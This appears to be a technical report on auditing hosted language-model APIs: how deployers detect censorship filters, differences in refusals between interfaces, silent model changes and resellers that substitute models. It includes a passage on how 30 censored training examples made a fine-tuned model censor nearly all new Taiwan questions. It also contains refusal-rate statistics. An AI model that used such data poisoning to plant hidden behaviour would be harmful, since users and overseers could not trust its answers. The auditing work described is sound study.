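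Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions sent to its Kimi K2.6 model. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Spörer then sent the identical requests through a proxy, NanoGPT, and got answers to all 20. If NanoGPT served the model it advertised, the block was on the route through Moonshot's API, not in the model's weights. Few requests were affected. Apart from Kimi's 20 rejections, there were 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts with Chinese models. But a deployer who analyses Moutai's accounts could run into the filter repeatedly.

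Naseh and colleagues found no sign of censorship when they used R1's weights to summarise or translate sensitive articles. So if a hosted model rejects a routine question about a document because of a name in the text, the cause is more likely to be a filter around the model than the model itself.

Counting errors and refusals together hides which part of the system blocked a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) records Qwen's "data_inspection_failed" error as a refusal, which makes sense for measuring what users can get. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes similar errors from Qwen3 Max to filtering on the server, but acknowledges that tests through cloud APIs alone may not fully separate filtering from training.

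### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

R1's visible reasoning allows another comparison, which needs only the hosted API. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 through DeepSeek's official API to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored, plus 20 unrelated topics as a baseline. They wrote in Chinese and looked for words from the topic's name in both the reasoning and the answer. Their score was

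relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

The API blocked 12 topics outright, four with the "Content Exists Risk" error and eight with an empty reply. Another 72 topics, about 11%, scored zero, meaning the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its words. None of the 20 baseline topics produced either result.

An answer that has little to do with the reasoning before it is good evidence that something suppressed the subject, but it doesn't show what did. DeepSeek's service might have replaced the answer, or R1 might have learned to reason about a subject and then avoid it in the answer. The score is also crude, since an answer that used only synonyms would get zero, while a stock statement about Taiwan could score well by repeating "Taiwan".

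Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's actual answers. But V3 is a different model and may just write differently. It also censored about 13% of Naseh and colleagues' questions when they ran it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running the same 646 prompts on R1's open weights would have been a better control, and would have helped show whether the service or the training was responsible.

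Qiu and colleagues found much less outright refusal than Naseh and colleagues had in *R1dacted*. The difference is more likely to be due to the prompts than to the models, since *R1dacted* used questions chosen because R1 censored them. Qiu and colleagues suggested that the earlier study had used distilled models with stricter moderation, but its main results came from the full R1, and the distilled models censored almost nothing.

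### What made attribution possible

The leaked traffic showed where a block occurred, and the open weights showed what remained without the service. Legal duties helped explain why the companies would filter at all. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to "uphold the core socialist values". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260, is more detailed and covers keyword libraries and banks of test questions that a service should refuse. A national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. Given these duties, it is very unlikely that four companies blocked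 the same Tiananmen question by accident.

Intent is harder to establish when the censorship is in a model's weights. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt found some bias towards censored Chinese text in every popular model they tested, including ChatGPT, which isn't legally available in mainland China. Models can learn this bias from web pages without anyone intending it, and it may not take much data. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Still, when R1 skips its reasoning and gives a stock reply, that looks more like a design choice than a bias learned from web pages.

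With a closed API, the deployer doesn't have the model's weights. If the model gives a vague but complete answer about an exploit, the deployer can't run it outside the provider's service to see how it would have answered. The provider may publish a usage policy, but this is usually a weaker guide than a legal duty because the provider writes the policy and can change it.

A deployer can save the raw stream and note whether any text arrived before an error, which may help show whether the provider blocked the question or the answer. But if the provider holds back the text until its checks are finished, a block on the answer will look like a block on the question.

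## Refusals compared across interfaces, models and dates

Researchers who can't run a closed model themselves have compared its answers with those of the nearest substitute, such as the same model on the provider's website, the same API a few weeks earlier, or other companies' models. Differences are easy to find this way but harder to explain, because each substitute may differ from the service under test in several ways at once.

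### The API against the website

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through each model's API and public website. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and other subjects such as drugs and violence. One researcher in California collected all 400 answers within a week in October 2025 and opened a new chat for each statement on the websites, so location and earlier conversation can't explain the differences between the answers.

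For each statement, judges decided which interface had given the more "moderated" answer, meaning one that refused, avoided the question, gave much less detail or included more warnings. They could also call both answers equally moderated, or neither. Two of the researchers judged the pairs together, and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged them separately.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter, of 100 | Gemini: API stricter | Ratio | ChatGPT: website stricter, of 100 | ChatGPT: API stricter | Ratio |
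|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6 | 4 | 1.5:1 | 3 | 1 | 3.0:1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 2.0:1 | 18 | 13 | 1.4:1 |
| Claude Haiku | 42 | 6 | 7.0:1 | 78 | 5 | 15.6:1 |

All the judges found the website stricter more often, and Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the providers apply different policies to the two interfaces. However, only Claude Haiku's counts are too lopsided to be chance. The humans saw a difference in strictness in only four ChatGPT pairs. If each of those was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as their 3 to 1 would occur about 62% of the time. For GPT-4o's split of 18 to 13, the chance is about 47%. The researchers also sent each statement only once through each interface, so some differences may be ordinary variation between answers.

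A reliable difference still wouldn't establish a difference in policy, because a website and an API are different products:

- The website may add hidden instructions. Lipphardt and colleagues put the same opening sentence before every statement, but it was a system prompt on the API and part of the user's message on the website.
- The default model and settings may differ. To match ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) used a separate API model name, "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it set the reasoning effort to high. ChatGPT still began each GPT-5.4 answer with a short preamble that was missing from the API's answers.
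- The website may search the web, while an API call usually does so only if the developer turns search on.
- The website may personalise its answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that identical prompts can get different answers from bare API calls and from real users' sessions. Lipphardt and colleagues cleared cookies between prompts to prevent this.

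The study also had no harmless statements for comparison, as its authors acknowledge. These would have helped show whether the websites were more cautious about sensitive subjects or just wrote differently about everything. The interfaces did differ in general style, with Gemini's answers 34% longer through the API and ChatGPT's about twice as long on the website.

Other comparisons suggest that websites are not always stricter than APIs. In February 2026, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Grok 4.1 Fast to score a pseudoscientific claim. Grok scored it about 75 through the API but 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs on the website. Gemini 3 gave a higher score on the website than through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, but that GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT.

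Comparing a company's website with its API is more useful to a deployer when the API is the stricter of the two. A stricter website is not upstream interference for the deployer, who buys the API. If the website repeatedly answers a question about an exploit and the API repeatedly refuses it, the company probably doesn't block the subject everywhere. The deployer still can't tell whether the difference comes from a filter on the API, a different default version or the website's hidden instructions.

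### What the judge counts

The ChatGPT ratio moved from 1.4:1 to 15.6:1 on exactly the same answers, so the choice of judge mattered enormously. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The humans and Claude Haiku agreed on 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Chance would give about 10%, so κ is about 0.04. No pair of these judges had a κ above 0.28 on moderation for either model.

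One reason is that the judges' instructions count both missing detail and extra warnings as moderation. If the website gives a full answer with two warnings and the API gives half as much information with none, either verdict is defensible. Of the statements that divided the judges most, 54% had answers that mixed information with cautions. The instructions to the two models also labelled each answer, apparently with the name of its interface, which could have influenced the verdicts.

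A fourth judge, a small classifier called DeBERTa, rated each answer on its own. It classed 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the share was lower on the website (78%) than through the API (89%). Lipphardt and colleagues report that DeBERTa's ratings support their conclusion, but that depends on combining the two models, which gives 82% for the websites and 58% for the APIs.

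This classifier may be unreliable. Lipphardt (2025), in *Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship*, explains that much of its training data came from GPT-3.5's answers to 102 "unsafe" prompts and 102 "safe" ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise sensitive subjects instead of restricted answers. In a larger set of answers, it flagged 54% as subtly moderated, while Gemini and GPT each flagged about 16%.

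Lipphardt reports that human checkers agreed with the classifier in 91% of cases, but Lipphardt defined moderation broadly. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society and Gemini disagreed, Lipphardt counted the reply as moderated. This definition may suit a study of which opinions models will endorse, but it would mislead a deployer who wants to know whether somebody altered an answer.

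Automatic judges are much more accurate on narrower questions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a language model judging whether answers complied agreed with human labels in 95 of 100 cases (κ = 0.857). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, on answers that its annotators had labelled unanimously. WildGuard matched their labels 96.3% of the time, and a simple search for stock phrases did so 90.0% of the time. But the annotators disagreed on about 11% of answers, many of which gave partial help. A deployer can therefore count outright refusals automatically with reasonable confidence, but should have people check claims that answers have become weaker.

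Filters can also block an automatic judge. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every attempt, with safety as the stated reason.

### The same articles over time

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, avoided some of these problems by requesting an answer they already knew. Their system, AI Watchman, sends a model a Wikipedia article with the instruction "repeat after me:", and a model that complies returns the article. The system uses fixed versions of 3,121 articles on 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's topic list, plus 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. In the summer of 2025 it began sending them to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's APIs about every two weeks.

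Software counts refusals by looking for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat". Dai and colleagues compiled the phrases by reading each model's first set of answers, and they needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. If a provider changes how its model words refusals, the measured refusal rate can therefore fall even if the model refuses just as often. The phrase lists also miss answers that replace the article's text without saying so. In April 2025, for example, DeepSeek responded to an article about Taiwan by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Comparing each answer with the original article would catch such replacements.

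AI Watchman measured refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5, which matched OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. However, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The length explanation was sometimes doubtful. GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for not repeating an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. GPT-5 also tended to offer summaries or edited versions, which the system didn't always count as refusals. The drop may therefore reflect a change in how the models decline as much as in how often they do.

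AI Watchman also detected two apparent changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, or from about two refusals to six, as each topic has about ten articles. The kind of one-sided test used earlier for ten requests on each of two days gives a p-value of about 0.085, before allowing for the hundreds of other topics. Refusals by GPT-5 and by OpenAI's separate moderation classifier did not rise, which is evidence against a new filter in front of all OpenAI's models.

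The evidence on abortion is better. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles in this category rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Dai and colleagues then repeated some prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control article.

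These repeats rule out bad luck as the cause of the refusals, but nobody had run the same 100 repeats before the apparent change. GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had not refused that article in the regular runs. At that rate, a single request would still get an answer a quarter of the time, so some of the refusals may not have been new.

Comparing dates keeps the prompts and the API fixed, so a website's hidden instructions and search tools can't explain a difference. AI Watchman's tables list the model only as "gpt-5", without a date, so that alias may have pointed to different versions on different dates. An updated filter or a change in the serving software could also explain a difference. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but they treat a connection as speculation. They are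 right to be cautious, because with 52 categories of social issues, some news story will fit almost any spike.

AI Watchman also graphs refusals from an imitation of ChatGPT, which combines OpenAI's moderation classifier with its newest GPT model. Refusals fall sharply in August 2025, when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, so the drop shows a difference between two named models, not a silent change. The imitation is also weak evidence about the real website because it leaves out any hidden instructions or search tools.

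A smaller set of prompts with more repeats gives clearer results. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 biology prompts five times each to three versions of Claude Opus, and counted a prompt as refused if most of the five attempts were refused. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, and version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more. If each of the 23 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance that all would be new refusals is about one in eight million. These were openly different versions, but a deployer could use the same design to compare one model name across dates, if it saved results before a problem appeared. Cost is a constraint, since one AI Watchman run on GPT-5 cost $150 to $210 without repeats.

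### A model against its peers

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare a model with models from other companies. They use software to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a question q and K models, the deviation of model M is its average distance from the others:

δ(q, M) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ_{k ≠ M} distance(e_M, e_k)

where e_M and e_k are the embeddings of the answers from M and from another model k. The distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction. Arbabi and Kerschbaum average δ over all the questions, then test whether the suspect model's average is higher than its peers'.

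For the second measure, a language model rates each answer from 1 (neutral) to 10 (full censorship or refusal). For each question, the researchers subtract the peers' median rating from the suspect model's. They take the median of these differences and repeatedly resample the questions to see how much it could vary.

The tests covered eight services. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek's own version of R1 had a deviation score of 0.056, compared with 0.023 for its peers (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁸). Its ratings were 6 or 7 points above its peers', depending on the judge. On 100 questions about American politics, it did not differ significantly from its peers. On 50 questions about Meta, the ratings of Meta's public chatbot differed from its peers' by 2.5 to 2.75 points.

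The two judges often disagreed about individual answers, with κ as low as 0.37, but reached the same conclusions about R1 and Meta's chatbot. The embeddings were less specific, and on the American questions they also flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, while neither judge found anything unusual. Distance between embeddings can reflect style as well as censorship, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum use it for screening and the judges for confirmation.

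Their strongest clue about the source is that neither R1 nor Llama 4, the model behind Meta's chatbot, stood out when Amazon hosted it. This suggests that the cause lies in the providers' own services, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Meta's chatbot is a consumer product, so hidden instructions, search tools or a different default version could all contribute.

The R1 result is also hard to reconcile with the heavy censorship that Naseh and colleagues found in the released weights. The two studies used different questions, and Amazon may run the model differently. For example, a host that stops R1 from skipping its reasoning might get franker answers from the same weights.

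The method's main weakness is that the peer models may share a bias. If the model behind the code-review tool refuses a question about an exploit and all seven peers refuse it too, the deviation will be close to zero, however strict the refusal. If the peers refuse and the suspect model answers, the embeddings will flag the suspect model. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of the peer models they used were Western and that others might have given different results. They also test each model in turn as the suspect, which can expose one odd peer but not a bias that all the models share.

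Comparing refusals across companies' models works better for subjects on which the companies have different interests, such as criticism of Meta, than for exploits, which many companies restrict for similar reasons. Even when only one model refuses, the comparison can't show whether the refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training.

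## Testing whether the model behind a name has changed

In 2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release, and OpenAI denied it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. Several of GPT-4's scores had fallen sharply.

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
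|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once non-code text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gave an opinion when asked a survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Many people read the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this reading confused behaviour with capability. A model may still be able to do something it no longer does in response to a particular prompt. They also criticised the tests in the paper's first version. The June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the website that judged the code accepted only a bare program. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the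 marks and found that GPT-4 had improved at these problems.

The prime-number result was also misleading. The first version of the paper tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". A model that calls every number composite scores 0% on a list of primes, 50% on an even mix and 100% on a list of composites, so the score depends mostly on the list. The later version used an even mix and still found a large fall in accuracy. But it drew its composites at random from a range where more than half of them are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot may therefore have recognised the easy composites and guessed the rest. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*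 that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The two snapshots had different names, so this was not a silent change, but the study's control measurement is still useful. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the survey questions changed. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Newer methods build on this comparison by measuring how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed, then testing whether answers from two dates differ by more than that, which doesn't require judging the quality of the answers.

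### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The deployer collects the API's answers to a set of prompts and compares them with reference answers to the same prompts. The reference answers can come from a copy of the open weights, or the deployer can have saved them from the same API a month earlier.

Long answers seldom match word for word, so the test needs a measure of partial similarity, called a kernel. The kernel that worked best was very simple. It lines up two answers, y and y′, and counts the positions at which they have the same token:

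k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

If each word is one token, "The bank opened in London" and "The bank began in London" match at four positions out of five. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, from three averages of this count:

MMD(P, Q) = E_PP[k] + E_QQ[k] − 2 E_PQ[k]

The first average compares pairs of reference answers, the second compares pairs of API answers, and the third compares a reference answer with an API answer. If the two sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 6 positions on average, two API answers at 9, and a reference answer and an API answer at 6. The MMD is then 6 + 9 − 2 × 6 = 3. The API's answers are more alike than the reference answers, as they would be if the provider had lowered the temperature.

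The estimate will rarely be exactly zero, even if nothing has changed. To find out how large it gets by chance, the deployer can pool the answers to each prompt, randomly shuffle them into two groups of the original sizes and recompute the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the proportion of these shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. The earlier calculation for refusals on Monday and Tuesday used the same reasoning, but it was simple enough to include every possible shuffle.

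The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. Gao and colleagues measured it by asking open models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, ten times each, for 50 tokens at a time. When they stored the models in coarser numerical formats or added a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written), the median power was 77.4% at the 5% significance level. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit parameters. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version 75% of the time.

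A deployer worried about new refusals should find the results on fine-tuning most relevant, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code and tested it on the Wikipedia snippets. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. So if a provider retrains a model to refuse questions about exploits, its answers on unrelated subjects may well change enough to reveal the retraining.

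In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from the same test on smaller models. Even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time. Detection also becomes harder if the provider uses the substitute for only some requests.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they seemed less varied than they should have been. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together.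 The company was also one of only two that had told customers about optimisations that could alter answers. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 per endpoint, so a deployer could easily afford an occasional audit.

### Reading the probabilities

Hourly monitoring of many endpoints requires a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes one for APIs that return each token with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these numbers.

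Comparing log probabilities can reveal a small model update much faster than counting sampled tokens. Suppose two tokens are tied at 50% each, and an update raises the first one's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises to 50.25%. A deployer who only counted tokens would need about 630,000 of them from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. The first token's log probability, however, rises from −0.693 to −0.688 in every response.

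In practice the numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed. The provider's machines process each request in a batch with other customers' requests, which affects the rounding, and successive requests may run on different hardware. The method therefore averages the log probability of each token i over several responses before and after, which gives a_i and b_i, and computes

S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

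where n is the number of different tokens observed. Shuffling the responses between the two periods gives a p-value, as with the MMD.

To measure how small a change a test can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of an open model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its parameters or adding random noise to them. A method's score, or AUC, is the probability that its test statistic is higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 290 copies of five small models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

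This method found 37 suspected changes on live endpoints, spread unevenly across providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, though its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Some changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens.

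The method's main weakness is that it works only if the provider returns log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers whose APIs did not in March 2025. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

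### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get almost the same sensitivity from ordinary text in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026). Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two candidate first tokens have almost exactly the same score, or logit. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can then determine which of the two appears.

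If only two tokens are in play and the first leads by a gap of δ, its share at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

Take the same tie and the same shift of 0.01 as before, but at temperature 0.01. Now δ/T is 1, so the first token's share jumps from 50% to about 73%. The number of samples needed in each period, for 80% power at the 5% level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

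With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.731, this gives about 66 samples, compared with 630,000 at temperature 1.

A low temperature helps only if the top tokens are tied. For two tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p(1 − p)/T², where p is the probability of one token and T is the temperature. When T is 0.01, this expression equals 2,500 at a tie. If the first token's logit is just 0.2 higher, the second token appears about twice in a billion draws, and the value drops to 0.00002. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the model's parameters, the ratio goes to zero as the temperature approaches zero if one token leads, and to infinity if two or more tie for the lead.

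Border inputs are fairly easy to find in practice, even though exact ties should be extremely rare, because computers round the scores and fluctuations from batching can push either of two close tokens ahead. B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature the API allows, and keeps those whose first token varies. A perfectly tied prompt has a 50% chance of giving the same token in both of two tries, and a 25% chance of giving it in all three of three tries. A fourth try would be worthwhile only if more than 75% of all prompts were border inputs.

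The deployer then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each, 15 requests in total. The simplest test reports a change if a token appears in one set but not in the other. With only three samples per prompt, this raises far too many false alarms, because a tied prompt that hasn't changed will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how much each token's share had changed and averaged this over the five prompts. If the prompts behave independently, all five will show only one token each by chance in about 1 in 1,000 checks.

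B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, where hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 78% of them. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints because their models reason before answering and the API hides the reasoning, so the first token never appears. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two others may have been similar swaps, but the evidence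 is indirect. All the endpoints were cheap, so the results are only weak evidence of how often the most expensive models change.

### False alarms from repeated testing

False alarms add up over days as they do over endpoints. Even if nothing changes, a deployer who runs a test at the 5% level every day has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and should expect about 18 in a year.

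The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests below 5%, each test must use a level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. In the tied-token example, this raises the number of samples from 66 to about 180, which is still affordable. The correction also holds when the tests are not independent. Daily tests often share one baseline, so an unlucky baseline will distort all of them. A deployer who tests several endpoints or sets of prompts separately must count those tests too, as Gao and colleagues did with their three sets.

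A Bonferroni correction tests each day separately, so it can miss a small change for months even though weak evidence appears every day. Sequential tests add up the evidence across days. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents one as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. The tester raises an alarm when the total reaches twenty units. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, even if the tester checks the total every day indefinitely.

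Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use a running total of this kind. Their system sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. When they tested it hourly on a model they controlled, it detected a different model, a version upgrade, new serving software and a coarser numerical format at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Some delay is unavoidable because a higher threshold prevents false alarms but takes longer to reach. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms.

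The live study of log probabilities handled the problem more crudely. It made roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, and testing each at the 5% level would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. The researchers instead reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule makes a false alarm unlikely, though the exact probability is unknown, and it may have missed many smaller changes.

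### What an alarm leaves open

Even after correcting for repeated tests, a monitor can raise alarms about changes that are real but unimportant. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several providers. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. A provider can produce this pattern without changing the model if it spreads requests over different kinds of hardware. In December the system raised an alarm about another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

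The tests also can't identify what changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", where another model takes its place. Both can trigger the same test result. Even the newest test for auditing resellers, which Miao, Huang and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, cannot by itself tell a substituted model from changes in the serving software.

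An alarm also doesn't mean that the answers got worse. Any of these tests would probably have flagged the GPT-4 snapshot of June 2023, which wrote better code in a less convenient format. A new reply to the letter "x" is even weaker evidence about quality. In the Llama audit, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap on programming problems. Deployers still have to score the model on their own tasks after an alarm, and no statistical test will establish whether the provider intended the change.

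These tests can also miss interference. A filter that acts only on questions about exploits won't change the answers to "x" or to Wikipedia snippets, so collecting more of those answers won't reveal it. The limits on AI development work in Claude Fable 5 are hard to detect for the same reason. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method designed to work even when providers recognise test prompts, but it is for models with open weights.

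Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, so the company with the code-review tool could run it on 25 questions about exploits, provided it had saved answers to them before the problem began. The choice of questions would still matter because the MMD is an average over prompts. If the filter catches only one of the 25 questions, its effect on that question is divided by 25 in the average. The company could test each question separately, but it would also have to correct for running 25 tests instead of one.

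## Resellers and gateways: finding which party made the change

A deployer can test a gateway more easily than a provider because the provider usually sells the same model directly. The deployer can send the same questions by both routes and compare the answers, even if the model is closed.

### Shadow APIs

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that use their own keys to resell access to proprietary models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the provider doesn't offer them. These services don't document where they send requests. OpenRouter doesn't count as a shadow API because it discloses its routing.

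The researchers started with 2,113 ICLR and ACL papers from 2024 that had public code. Of these, 92 used language model APIs, and 21 of the 92 called a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, added any new addresses they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

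In late 2025 the researchers tested eight models on three popular services, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. On 11 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official API did. In a trial on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine models 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time.

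Even so, some of the 11 mismatches are hard to explain as cheating. Four pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and a reseller has little reason to supply those instead. On two services, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was only 2 to 8 points below the official API's. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a substitute can keep up on standard tests is implausible here, because another small model they tried, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3% on the same competition. More likely, LLMmap was wrong or the services replaced only some of the answers.

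On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through all three shadow APIs, even though LLMmap identified the model correctly on all three. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with little or no reasoning to save money. The services' scores were nearly identical, which may mean that they shared a supplier or a default setting.

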